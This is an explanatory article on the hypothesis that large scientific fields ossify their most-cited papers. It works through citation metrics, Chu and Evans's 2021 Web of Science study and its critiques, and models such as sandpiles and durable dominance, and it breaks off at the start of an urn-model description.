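# Slowed canonical progress as scientific fields grow large

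## The claim, and how attention in science is measured

Slowed canonical progress is a proposed side effect of the growth of science. The argument is that when researchers in a field publish very many papers each year, their citations increasingly go to papers that are already famous, the list of famous papers stops changing, and new ideas seldom reach the whole field. Chu and Evans (2021) made this argument in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* and reported citation records from 241 subjects that were consistent with it. A field's "canon" here is the small set of papers it cites most in a given year, defined as the top 50, the top 0.1% or the top 1%, depending on the study. A canon has "ossified" when it hardly changes from one year to the next. Neither term implies a judgment about whether the papers deserve their place.

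The claim goes against the common view that more papers mean more progress. Chu and Evans themselves set out a decent case for that view. Even a minor paper makes a major shift in the field a little more likely, just as each grain added to a sandpile makes an avalanche a little more likely. And the more papers a field publishes, the better the odds that at least one contains something important. Universities and governments act on this reasoning when they count publications to decide whom to promote or which country leads.

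The dispute is about what happens to good ideas after publication, and both sides can accept that a larger field contains more of them. Readers have limited time. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Merton cited a finding that an individual chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. If the number of papers doubles and reading time does not, readers need shortcuts. Chu and Evans think the main one is to place each new paper by its relation to works everyone already knows. Authors who expect this tie their papers to the same well-known works, which adds to those works' citations.

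The argument is about field size, the number of papers a field publishes in one year. This differs from growth rate, since a tiny field can double in a year and still be tiny.

### What a citation records

A citation is an entry in a paper's reference list that points to an earlier work. Research on scientific attention is mostly research on citations, because they form a permanent public record that a computer can count, whereas reading leaves almost no public trace. Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, treat citation counts as the scientific counterpart of online views and comments, a measure of how strongly a work resonates among researchers. Citations are a reasonable proxy for attention because an author who cites a paper has normally at least come across it.

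Citation counts are a much weaker proxy for truth or value than for attention. Inferring "B learned something from A" from "B cites A" assumes that citations always mark a flow of knowledge. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, point out that many do not, since some are rhetorical, some are critical, and many are perfunctory. A refuted paper collects citations from the people who refute it, and a convenient laboratory recipe can collect thousands from people who merely followed it. Valuable work can also go uncited. Gregor Mendel's papers on heredity, which founded genetics, would have had a citation count near zero at the time, and Merton recalls that Mendel was so disappointed by the silence that he refused to publish his further results.

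In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), written when he was beginning to count papers, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the yearly number of papers as a rough sign of activity in a field. He also warned that making a measurement is much easier than finding out what one has measured.

### Older ideas behind the claim

Price counted the literature in physics, and in the mathematics of determinants and matrices up to about 1880, and found that it grew exponentially, doubling every ten to twelve years. Pendlebury recounts in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price knew science could not sustain such growth.

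Merton argued that fame in science leads to more fame. He gave the name "Matthew effect", after the Bible verse in which those who have are given more, to the habit of crediting eminent scientists too much and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He also expected the effect to strengthen as the literature grew, because readers who cannot keep up look for cues such as a familiar name. Chu and Evans proposed a similar mechanism half a century later, but for famous papers rather than famous authors.

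Preferential attachment applies the same idea to networks, with papers gaining citations in proportion to those they already have. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* models an early version with an urn for each paper. In the simplest case, the urn starts with one red ball and one black. Drawing red counts as a citation and adds another red ball, so the chance of a citation is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one citation and 3/4 after two. Drawing black adds nothing, so an uncited paper only misses a citation, whereas in Merton's verse those who have little lose even that. In 1999, Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* showed that growth and preferential attachment together are enough to produce the very uneven distribution of links they observed in real networks.

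Preferential attachment favors papers that are already highly cited, but it can also help new ones. A few early citations make further citations more likely, so a good paper can gain attention over the years. Chu and Evans predicted that in very large fields, this gradual accumulation no longer brings a new paper into the ranks of the most cited.

The claim also draws on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that researchers spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles inside a paradigm (a shared body of theory, method and model solutions), until a breakthrough replaces the paradigm. If he was right, new works should become the most cited after a revolution, and older ones should be cited less. A canon that never changes would then be worrying, but only if the most-cited papers are the ones that set out the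 paradigm.

### The measures, worked through on ten papers

Take an invented field with ten established papers, P to Y. In the first year researchers publish 50 new papers and in the second year 100, each with two references, and all the references go to the ten. (Nobody cites the new papers yet, which keeps the table small.)

| Paper | Citations, year 1 | Share, year 1 | Citations, year 2 | Share, year 2 | Rank, year 1 → 2 |
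|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 30% | 80 | 40% | 1 → 1 |
| Q | 20 | 20% | 30 | 15% | 2 → 3 |
| R | 14 | 14% | 34 | 17% | 3 → 2 |
| S | 10 | 10% | 12 | 6% | 4 → 5 |
| T | 8 | 8% | 10 | 5% | 5 → 6 |
| U | 6 | 6% | 14 | 7% | 6 → 4 |
| V | 5 | 5% | 8 | 4% | 7 → 7 |
| W | 4 | 4% | 6 | 3% | 8 → 8 |
| X | 2 | 2% | 2 | 1% | 9 → 10 |
| Y | 1 | 1% | 4 | 2% | 10 → 9 |

**Citation share** is a paper's citations in a year divided by all citations made within the field that year. Raw counts mislead because the total can grow too. Paper S's citations rose from 10 to 12, but its share fell from 10% to 6% because the total doubled. This growth in the total is called citation inflation. In real science, it comes partly from longer reference lists but more from the growing number of papers. Leibel and Bornmann cite an estimate of about 5% a year.

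Shares also provide a check on preferential attachment. If citations in year 2 had been distributed in proportion to those in year 1, P would have received 60 of the 200 and kept its 30% share, but it received 80. Proportional attachment leaves expected shares unchanged, or lowers them when new papers are added to the list, so a paper whose share keeps rising has had luck or an advantage beyond its existing citations.

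**The Gini coefficient** summarizes the column of shares in one number. It equals the average gap in share between two papers drawn at random (the same paper can be drawn twice), divided by twice the average share. In year 1 the average gap is 9.08 percentage points and the average share is 10%, so the coefficient is 9.08 / 20 = 0.454. In year 2 the average gap is 10.52 points and the coefficient is 0.526. Equal shares would give 0. If one paper had a 100% share, the coefficient would be 0.9 with ten papers and would approach 1 as the number of papers grew.

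**The Spearman rank correlation** compares the order of the papers in the two yearly lists and ignores the size of their shares. With n papers, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. Q, R, S, T, X and Y each moved one place and U moved two, so the sum of d² is 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/990, or about 0.94. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give something near 0, and a full reversal gives −1.

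When applied only to the top of a list, the measure misses papers that newly enter it. The five most-cited papers of year 1 keep the same relative order in year 2 except that Q and R swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.90. But U has pushed T out of the top five, and the calculation leaves U out. To capture turnover in both membership and order, Houssard and colleagues enter each paper in a yearly list several times, more often the higher it ranks, and measure how far the two padded lists overlap. If the top paper of five is entered five times and the fifth paper once, the lists for the two years share 12 entries out of a combined 18. That similarity of 0.67 suggests a somewhat less settled field than the correlation of 0.90 does.

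**The disruption index**, D, belongs to a single paper. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it for patents in 2017, and Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, carried it over to research papers. The formula is

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

and the three counts, which Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, describe under other letters, sort the later papers by what they cite:

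- n_i is the number that cite the paper in question and none of the works in its reference list;
- n_j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of those works;
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of those works and leave the paper out.

Suppose paper U cited papers P and Q. Over the two years, 20 papers cited U, of which 13 cited neither P nor Q and 7 also cited P or Q. Another 130 papers cited P or Q but not U. Then D = (13 − 7) / 150 = 0.04. The index would be 1 if every later paper cited U without its sources, as though U had made them obsolete, and −1 if every one cited U together with a source.

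In this example, n_k has the largest effect on D. Without those 130 papers, D would be 0.30, but the popularity of P and Q brings it closer to zero. Negative scores also move towards zero, so a paper that mainly consolidates its sources looks less consolidating the more other people cite those sources without citing it. Leibel and Bornmann regard this inconsistency as a serious threat to the index. Disruption also differs from novelty, since a wholly original paper that nobody cites scores 0.

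Wu and colleagues use two physics papers to illustrate what D adds to a plain citation count. Per Bak's paper on self-organised criticality drew about as many citations as a paper by a group that included Wolfgang Ketterle on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that theorists had predicted long before. Most later authors cited Bak's paper without its references, but they almost always cited the condensation paper together with its predecessors. The condensation paper therefore has a low D, yet it won Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, so a low D does not imply poor work.

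Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, interpret D more narrowly, as the degree to which a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, the way light bulbs displaced candles. Even this narrower interpretation is disputed. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that D falls mechanically as reference lists lengthen. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, deny this. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) questions whether citing a paper without its references is any indication of originality.

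### Concentration, turnover and progress

"Citations are concentrating", "the canon is frozen" and "science is slowing down" are separate claims, though writers on this subject easily move from one to the next. The ten papers illustrate the difference between the first two. If P and Y swap their year-2 citations, the least-cited paper of year 1 becomes the most cited and the old leader drops to ninth. The Gini coefficient stays at exactly 0.526, because the shares are the same and only the papers holding them have changed. The rank correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.07. The field is as unequal as before, but its canon is no longer frozen. Online media are usually thought to work somewhat like this. As Houssard and colleagues describe it, a few items capture a large part of everyone's attention and lose it within a short time.

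In the opposite case, the shares run from 14.5% down to 5.5% in steps of one point, in the same order both years. Attention is then spread fairly evenly, with a Gini coefficient of only 0.165, but the ranking doesn't change, so the rank correlation is 1.

None of these numbers measures progress in knowledge, as Chu and Evans acknowledge with an example. The most-cited article in molecular biology is Marion Bradford's 1976 description of a way to measure small quantities of protein with a dye. It has ranked first every year since 1982, yet few people would call molecular biology stagnant over that period. A standard method can remain at the top of the list for decades because researchers use it to make discoveries. Progress might also occur in specialties too small to affect a field-wide list. Conversely, a canon that changed every year could simply reflect fashion.

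An ossified canon is evidence of slower progress only if important new ideas normally must enter the canon to have an effect. This assumption is plausible for Kuhn's revolutions but doubtful for the steady accumulation of results, which is most of what scientists do. Chu and Evans write cautiously that progress "may be slowed". To connect their citation data with progress, they use separate evidence on how much effort and money it takes to produce a given scientific gain.

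## The 2021 study of 241 subjects

To test the claim, Chu and Evans used the Web of Science, a commercial database of journal articles and their reference lists. Their data covered 1960 to 2014 and included 90,637,277 papers and 1,821,810,360 citations. The database sorts journals into 241 subjects, such as Oncology or Applied Physics, and Chu and Evans treated each subject as a field. They ranked papers only by citations from new papers in the same subject, so a citation from a chemistry journal doesn't affect a physics paper's rank in physics.

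Each data point is one subject in one year. Chu and Evans drew separate trend lines for ten large subjects, and Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) and Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) both wrongly described the study as covering ten fields.

The theory behind the study came from research on business. In 2018 Chu had published an account of "durable dominance", in which a crowd of new competitors protects the market leaders instead of threatening them. In the slides for a later talk, Chu (2022), in *Too many papers?*, lists mutual funds, beer, Tom Cruise and Radiohead as other examples. In science, besides the readers' reliance on familiar papers, the theory holds that new ideas arriving all at once crowd each other out. Chu and Evans derived six predictions about what happens when a field publishes more papers a year:

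1. New citations go more heavily to the most-cited papers.
2. The list of most-cited papers changes less from one year to the next.
3. A new paper is less likely ever to join the canon.
4. The papers that do join it no longer get there gradually.
5. Fewer new papers disrupt earlier work, and more of them develop it.
6. A new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

All six predictions held, which Physics Today counted as a strength of the study, but they are not six independent tests. If the same papers stay at the top year after year, fewer new ones can get there, so the second prediction largely implies the third.

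### The papers at the top

For the first prediction, Chu and Evans give figures from Electrical and Electronic Engineering, the largest subject in their data. The table shows how citations in the subject were divided when the subject was at three different sizes. The two middle columns were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Papers published that year | Top 0.1% | Rest of the top 1% | Between the top 1% and the median | Bottom half |
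|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 7.1% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 8.4% | about 68% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 11.0% | about 63% | just over 20% |

The most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when a subject published 10,000 papers a year and 5.7% when it published 100,000. In the largest subjects, the Gini coefficient for citations is around 0.5, which Chu and Evans compare to income inequality in the most unequal countries.

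"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" attributes the growing inequality in citations to the most-cited papers, but in engineering this fits only the later stage of growth. As the field grew from 10,000 to 50,000 papers a year, the bottom half's share of citations fell by about 23 percentage points. The top 1% gained only 3.3 points, and the rest went to papers in the upper half but below the top 1%. Between 50,000 and 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% gained another 4.8 points, this time from that middle group.

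To test the second prediction, which concerns turnover, Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject and year and calculated the correlation with the following year's ranking. The fitted correlation is 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000.

To explain the difference, they estimated what fraction of its citations a paper keeps from one year to the next. In small fields, the most-cited papers lose citations about as fast as the others do, partly because luck can put a paper near the top for one year. In fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% lose none on average. Papers just outside the top 1% lose about 17% a year, and the loss approaches 25% for those at the fifth percentile from the top and below. If one paper from each of these three groups had 100 citations this year and these rates held, then in five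 years the first would still get 100 a year, the second about 39 and the third about 24.

These are raw counts, so a paper that stays at 100 citations in a growing field slowly loses citation share. The typical canonical paper keeps its rank because citations to the papers below it fall much faster, not because its own share is growing.

### The prospects of new papers

Chu and Evans fitted the remaining measures across all subjects. The entry for the time to reach the canon covers only papers published in 1980.

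| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to reach the top 0.1%, for papers that ever do | 9 years | not given | under 1 year |
| Papers with D above 0 | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

They also found that a paper's chance of reaching the top 0.1%, even for a single year, falls as its field grows. The economist Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder* that in smaller fields, more than 0.1% of new papers got into the top 0.1% at some point, which implies that new papers were replacing those at the top. In the largest fields, the chance no longer exceeds 0.1%.

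The few papers that enter a large field's canon seem to do so very quickly. Chu and Evans take this as a sign that the papers did not rise by preferential attachment, which takes time. Chu told Axios that success in large fields is "predetermined socially rather than scholarly". The citation data show that the rise was fast, but not whether reputation or quality caused it.

The figure of under a year is also doubtful. Chu describes the largest fields as orders of magnitude bigger than they were a decade earlier, so few subjects, if any, can have published 100,000 papers in 1980. It is probably an extrapolation from smaller subjects. A straight line from nine years at 1,000 papers to one year at 100,000 would give negative waiting times for some fields with fewer than 200,000 papers.

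To test the two predictions about disruption, Chu and Evans used scores that Wu and colleagues had already calculated. The fall from 49% to 13% is the more informative result because it uses only the sign of D. The sign depends only on n_i and n_j, so the problematic n_k, the number of papers that cite a paper's sources but not the paper itself, cannot change it.

To be in the top 5%, a paper needs a D of at least 0.0256. D is pulled towards zero by a large n_k, the number of later papers that cite the paper's references but not the paper itself. If authors in large fields cite the same famous works, their papers will have a large n_k whether or not they are original. Some of the drop from 8.8% to 0.6% may therefore reflect the concentration of citations that the study had already measured. Longer reference lists could lower both figures, because each added source is another that later authors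 might cite.

### How much of the pattern is due to size

The rise in rank correlation from 0.25 at 1,000 papers to 0.74 at 100,000 comes from comparing all subjects and years together. This range spans two tenfold increases, so the average rise per tenfold increase is (0.74 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.245. But a subject that publishes 100,000 papers differs from one that publishes 1,000 in other ways too. Its figures probably come from a more recent year, and its researchers may have different citation habits unrelated to size.

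Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, report a regression that allows for both differences. It gives each subject its own baseline (a "fixed effect"), so that it compares oncology only with oncology in other years. It also includes the calendar year. The result is roughly

rank correlation = subject's baseline + 0.091 × log₁₀(papers that year) + 0.006 × year

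A tenfold increase in the number of papers adds about 0.09 to the correlation, because it raises the logarithm by 1. The estimate barely changes, to 0.090, when the model uses a separate term for each calendar year instead of a linear trend across years.

That is a little over a third of 0.245. Growth from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would by itself raise a field's correlation from 0.25 to about 0.43. The other 0.31 in the headline comparison reflects the passage of time and lasting differences between subjects.

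Chu and Evans note that tenfold growth has about the same effect as 15 years of a field's maturing. But fields seldom grow that fast. If the number of papers doubles every ten to twelve years, as Price found for physics, tenfold growth takes 33 to 40 years. Over that period, the year term adds 0.20 to 0.24 and size adds 0.09. By their estimates, time therefore accounts for more than twice as much of the ossification in such a field as size does.

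The regression may underestimate the effect of field size. All of science grew over these decades, and if researchers feel overloaded by the literature as a whole and not just by their own subject's output that year, the year term absorbs part of the effect. Errors in counting a subject's papers, for example when the database adds journals, would also tend to shrink the estimate. The regression could instead overestimate the effect if something else changed in fields just as they grew. The figure of 0.09 is better supported than 0.245, but it is still a correlation.

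The 1960 starting date may also have inflated the main comparison. If the cited papers also had to date from 1960 or later, as the description of the data implies, the most-cited list for 1962 could contain no paper more than two years old. Such a list would change quickly in any field, and most fields were small in those early years. Separate terms for each year remove any part of this distortion that was common to all subjects.

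The supplement has such a regression only for the rank correlation. It has charts of the ten largest subjects for the Gini coefficient and for the chance and speed of entering the canon, but nothing comparable for disruption. The data file that Chu and Evans (2021) released includes yearly values of the Gini coefficient and both entry measures for every subject, so others could run the same test on them. The apparent effect of size on the rank correlation shrank by almost two-thirds in this test, so the other headline figures shouldn't be taken as effects of size until someone has tested them the same way.

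### Whether experienced authors changed their habits

As a field grows, its citations might shift towards the canon because newcomers who trained in a crowded field cite differently, or because all authors change how they cite. Chu and Evans examined this in Electrical and Electronic Engineering by comparing each author's citations across years. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was 1.8 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%, 2.1 points more likely to go to one in the top 1%, and 2.2 points less likely to go to one in the bottom half.

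A second set of regressions did not use the within-author comparison. In these, the field's current size had 16 to 30 times as much effect on citations to the top papers as its size when the author first published. Chu and Evans conclude that growth forces even veteran authors to change how they read and cite.

Their own table gives reason to doubt this, because it also has a coefficient for calendar year, which is −0.003 for the top 1%. In a field of constant size, an author's chance of citing a top-1% paper would fall by 0.3 percentage points a year. Tenfold growth would offset this decline only if it took no more than about seven years. In a field growing more slowly than that, the regression implies that authors cited the top 1% less as their careers went on. The regression clearly supports the idea that veterans turn to the canon only for the top 0.1%, where the yearly decline is close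 to zero.

Separating the effect of growth from the effect of time is very difficult in a single subject. The field has only one size in each year, so even a huge number of citations covers at most 55 different sizes. The estimate for the top 1% is 0.065 without the within-author comparison and 0.021 with it, so much of the shift came from changes in which authors were publishing. The size of the field when authors entered it does not seem to explain those changes.

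### Field age and smaller discoveries

Chu and Evans say their analysis cannot rule out other causes. The alternative they take most seriously is the age of a field. Researchers in a young field may try many approaches before settling on a productive set of ideas, and that success may then attract more researchers and more papers. In that case, the stable canon would cause the growth rather than result from it.

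One of their replies is that field size still matters after the regression controls for the calendar year. This also controls for a field's age, because each subject has its own baseline and every field gets one year older each year. But the regression assumes that all fields mature along the same path, so it cannot account for a field that settles on its canon suddenly and then booms, as the rival explanation describes.

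Chu and Evans also point to Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, where the effects of size and time are easier to separate because the number of papers and the calendar year had a correlation of only 0.32. The canon there was still more stable in years with more papers. This seems to be their best evidence against field age as the explanation, although they show it in a chart and do not test it formally. They also doubt that a field's first canon could be the best basis for research for many decades. They may be right, but the dispute is over whether researchers were missing something better.

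Houssard and colleagues, using other databases, also found that lists of the top 50 papers became more stable over the decades. This does not help much to separate the effect of field size from that of field age, because either could explain a trend over time.

Clancy uses the same citation data to support a different explanation, that discoveries are getting smaller. If new papers contain fewer important findings, they will fail to displace older ones even when readers have plenty of time to consider them. Clancy also mentions that older papers have had more time to collect citations. Other factors should favor new papers, since they can be written for a larger audience and since scientists stop citing discoveries that have become common knowledge, such as Newton's on gravity. The separate year terms would account for a decline in discovery that affected all fields equally. But if the decline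 was steeper in the fields that grew fastest, the regression would wrongly attribute its effect to field size.

### Whether a subject is the right unit

A subject's most-cited list can also miss progress within its specialties. Suppose a subject publishes 100,000 papers a year across 100 specialties of 1,000 each. A new idea cited by half the papers in its specialty gets 500 citations that year, while a laboratory method cited by 2% of papers in the whole subject gets 2,000. The list could fill up with shared methods and hardly change, even if every specialty replaced its leading ideas every few years. If large subjects are large mainly because they contain more specialties, their canons would look more ossified for this reason alone.

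The Web of Science subjects are rough categories. *Practical method to reclassify Web of Science articles into unique subject categories* (2020) reports that the database assigns subjects to journals, not to individual papers, and that a journal can have up to six. Two people who described the system's history, quoted in *Revisiting Relative Indicators and Provisional Truths* (2018), wrote that staff assigned journals by "subjective, heuristic methods". They thought the results were good enough in many fields but crude in many others.

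*Rivals for the crown* (2010) defends the subjects and reports no convincing evidence of large-scale errors, but allows that some subjects may be too mixed. Such mixing matters more here than errors do. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) cites a study that found large differences in citation practice within three medical subjects. Two of them, surgery and cardiology, are among the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data.

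Chu and Evans reply that studying smaller units on this scale would require more precise paper classifications than were available. That seems too strong. Nine years earlier, Waltman and van Eck (2012), in *A new methodology for constructing a publication-level classification system of science*, had sorted almost ten million papers into research areas using the citations between them and released the software. They also mention an earlier system that divided more than 5.5 million papers among over 84,000 areas.

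A fairer version of the reply is that Waltman and van Eck covered only 2001 to 2010, whereas Chu and Evans would have needed to follow specialties as they split and merged over 55 years. It would also be somewhat circular to define the areas by citations and then measure how citations are distributed within them.

Evans later worked with much smaller units. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), Kang, Danziger and colleagues followed 28,504 biomedical subfields, each made up of a starting article and the papers PubMed lists as related to it. Attention collapsed in 4,480 of them, about one in six. One of these subfields covered attempts to regrow heart muscle from stem cells. A 2002 paper on it by Piero Anversa's group drew citations very rapidly for five years, but other researchers could not reproduce the findings, and journals eventually retracted more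 than 30 related papers.

Attention clearly moves at the level of subfields. However, Kang and colleagues counted a subfield as collapsing when its two-year change in citations was among the worst 0.5% of all such changes, so some subfields had to qualify, and the number of collapses depends on this definition. A fall in a subfield's total citations also doesn't show whether the leading papers inside healthy subfields are being replaced.

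Kang and colleagues also describe a 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy that rose to prominence in a way Chu and Evans think has become rare in large fields. Citations came slowly at first, and the idea spread to distant research groups before it drew wide attention. Tasuku Honjo, whose team worked on it, shared the Nobel Prize in 2018. This example shows that such a rise was still possible in biomedicine, though not how common it is.

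Chu and Evans also reply that the Web of Science subjects correspond closely to real journals and university departments. Professors pass on a view of the whole field through courses and reading lists, and departments hire and promote along the same lines. This is a good reason to care about field-wide attention, especially for researchers' careers, but it doesn't show that an idea needs it to be useful.

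### Bradford's paper and the question of progress

Bradford's protein test, which long topped molecular biology's list, is relevant to this last point. Chu and Evans mention it as a concession in their paper, but in Chu's slides it appears under a question about whether science is stuck in less and less productive areas.

Bradford's 1976 paper ranks first in its subject partly because the way Chu and Evans built their dataset keeps out its two main competitors. Pendlebury's *The 4 Most Cited Papers* ranks a 1951 paper by Oliver Lowry and colleagues, which describes an older way to measure protein, far above all others in citation records from 1955 to 1987. The dataset excludes that paper because it starts in 1960. *The top 100 papers*, on Science on the Net, reproduces *Nature*'s list of the 100 most-cited papers in science, where Lowry comes first, a protein-analysis method by Ulrich Laemmli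 second and Bradford third. Laemmli published his method in *Nature*, and the Web of Science puts general journals in a separate multidisciplinary category. A list headed by Lowry would have seemed to change even less over time, but it would have been just as much a list of laboratory methods.

Physics Today considers whether methods papers explain the whole finding, since a field with more scientists has more people to use and cite them. The magazine rejects this explanation for physics because the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods. One of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. This argument is reasonable for one journal, and it suggests that a stable canon means different things in different subjects. It does not rule out the methods explanation for biochemistry, which is also among the ten largest subjects.

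Bradford seems not to regard the paper as a landmark. In Times Higher Education's *One of most cited papers ever 'was just my grad school work'* (2016), he said it was not his main contribution to science. According to the *Nature* list, many biochemists now consider both his test and Lowry's a little outdated. That gives Chu and Evans some support, since it suggests that a paper can remain among the most cited after better alternatives have appeared. Still, a laboratory may lose very little by measuring protein with a slightly old method.

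Chu and Evans argue that progress has nonetheless slowed, citing evidence on research effort from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Below the Surface* (2026) gives the Bloom team's estimate that research productivity in the United States has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. Clancy explains that the team studied technological progress, using measures such as crop yields and the density of computer chips, and that it is unclear whether progress itself has slowed, because far more people now do research. The decline began about three decades before Chu and Evans's data do, and a national total cannot show whether large fields have done worse than small ones.

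## Models of why growth would fix the most-cited papers in place

Chu and Evans give two reasons why a large yearly output of papers would protect the position of the most-cited ones, one based on readers' limited time and the other on how new ideas spread. Either could be true without the other. Other models leave out reader psychology and are meant to produce a stable canon from simple rules about who cites what.

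### Overloaded readers

The overload argument assumes that reading time is limited and that readers cope by relating each new paper to famous ones. Chu and Evans say the same of reviewers. An idea that fits no familiar work is then less likely to get past reviewers or find readers, so fewer authors attempt a breakthrough.

Few people would dispute that reading time is limited. The premise that busy readers rely on famous papers is weaker, because they can also specialize, follow a handful of colleagues, or trust a search engine. The argument holds only if most readers rely on the same works, and readers who specialize will know the leading papers of their specialty rather than those of the whole field.

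The extra citations to famous papers may also do less harm than they seem to. Chu and Evans borrow the phrase "intellectual badges" for famous papers that authors cite to signal what kind of work they are doing. Adding such a citation takes little effort and may not detract from a paper's original idea. Citations could therefore become more concentrated while readers paid as much attention to new ideas as before.

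### Ideas that block one another

According to the interference argument, an idea usually reaches a whole field slowly, as a few people read and cite it, others find it through their citations, and so on. If many other new ideas arrive in the meantime, they all compete for the same readers, and each stops spreading before it becomes widely known, even if it is good.

This argument draws on the sandpile model, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described in their 1987 work on self-organised criticality, mentioned earlier as an example of a disruptive paper. Grains fall one at a time on random squares of a grid. In the usual version, a square that reaches four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbors, which may then topple too. All the toppling that one grain sets off counts as a single avalanche. Eventually the pile settles into a state where most avalanches are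 tiny but a few cross the entire grid.

That is the optimistic picture of science, in which any paper might start a landslide. But it depends on patience. Adami and Chu, in *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes*, explain that avalanches of every size appear only because the experimenter waits for each one to finish before dropping the next grain. (This is the same Johan Chu, who was a physicist before he studied business.) They treat an avalanche as a family tree in which each toppling causes *m* further topplings on average, with

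m = 1 / (1 + R_c / R_p)

where R_c is the rate at which new competitors arrive and R_p is the rate at which existing groups grow. When m is below 1, an avalanche dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − m) topplings. If competitors arrive at a hundredth of the rate at which existing groups grow, m is 0.99 and the average avalanche has 101 topplings. At a tenth of the rate it has 11, and at an equal rate it has 2.

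For the interference argument to hold, Chu and Evans must assume that the speed at which ideas spread doesn't keep up with the number of papers. Doubling the number of researchers roughly doubles the number of new papers, which raises R_c, but it also doubles the number of people who might pick up an idea and cite it. If ideas then spread twice as fast, R_p doubles too and m stays the same. This assumption seems plausible, because reading and reacting to a paper takes months however many people do it. Adami and Chu derived the formula for a population of constant size. In a growing population m can reach or exceed 1, so growth in itself works against interference.

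They checked the formula against simulated organisms and the fossil record of marine animals, where it did well. But all their sandpile simulations dropped sand infinitely slowly. So Chu and Evans are relying on an inference from the formula when they cite this work for the claim that rapidly falling sand produces small avalanches that interfere with each other.

Simulations of faster dropping give a more complicated result. In *Avalanche Merging and Continuous Flow in a Sandpile Model*, avalanches merge as the sand falls faster, until the pile flows continuously. *Scaling of avalanche queues in directed dissipative sandpiles* also reports continuous flow, and finds that it destroys the long-range correlations present when sand falls slowly. This loss of correlations fits the interference argument better, since distant parts of the pile stop responding to each other.

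*Persistent dynamic correlations in self-organized critical systems away from their critical point* gives a condition for avalanches in a sandpile to overlap. The condition depends on the rate at which grains drop on each site multiplied by the square of the pile's length, so a pile twice as long has four times the effective rate. By analogy, as a field grows, its ideas would overlap more even if each researcher published no more than before.

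The sandpile analogy's main weakness is that it gives no reason for the most-cited papers to stay in place. A pile in continuous flow is the opposite of a frozen one, and nothing in the model corresponds to a famous paper. At most, the model explains why no single new paper can be credited with a field-wide change. Sand also moves only to neighboring squares, whereas a leading journal or a search engine can show a paper to a whole field at once.

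### Durable dominance

The explanation for why leaders stay on top comes from research on business. *Durable Dominance*, Chu's doctoral dissertation (2014), argues that a flood of new competitors can protect a market leader by crowding the firms just below it. Suppose a market has one leader and ten firms that might overtake it. Customers can compare all eleven, and sooner or later one of the ten may win. If 90 more firms similar in size to the challengers enter, nobody will compare all 101. Customers can still easily recognize the leader, but the challengers must now compete with each other for attention. The argument requires only that no newcomer enters at the leader's size.

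Chu also describes a way for leaders to become safe from being overtaken without crowding. If a firm's revenue changes by a random percentage each year, a small firm can reach the top after a run of good years. If revenue instead rises or falls at random by a fixed amount, the small firm never reaches the top. Chu's example is Bill Gates, who then had about $70 billion. If everyone gained or lost $1,000 a day, 50 years of losses would cost Gates less than $20 million, and a penniless student who gained every day would still have less than $20 million.

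Data on American mutual funds from 1980 to 2010 supported the theory. When a fund with similar holdings entered the market, 96.5% of existing funds attracted less new money, but the largest 1.3% gained almost $70 million on average. Chu (2018), in *A Theory of Durable Dominance*, added simulations in which competitors' sizes changed less once many new competitors had entered, and the leader's expected time at the top became significantly longer.

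The dissertation suggests in passing that popular ideas could become dominant in the same way. Crowding applies to science reasonably well, since new papers start with no citations and readers can't compare hundreds of them. But an investor can put each dollar into only one fund, while an author can cite the famous paper and several of its challengers together. Crowding would therefore hurt papers just below the canon less than it hurts funds.

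The other part of the theory conflicts with most models of citation. In Chu's account, the tendency of the rich to get richer lets newcomers catch up, and leaders become safe when it disappears. In the urn models below, the same tendency keeps old papers on top. The two views treat luck differently. In Chu's equation, a large firm's revenue swings by as large a percentage as a small firm's, so ranks keep changing. In an urn model, each citation is a separate draw, so luck mostly averages out for a paper with hundreds of citations and its lead is secure. Real papers probably fall in between, because a famous paper can lose a large part of its citations at once when a new discovery makes it obsolete.

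### The urn model, step by step

Houssard and colleagues built a simulation to find out whether growth alone can produce an aging, stable canon. It has two urns, one for papers that someone has cited and one for papers that nobody has cited yet. Each simulated year runs as follows:

1. A batch of new papers appears, and each makes ten references.
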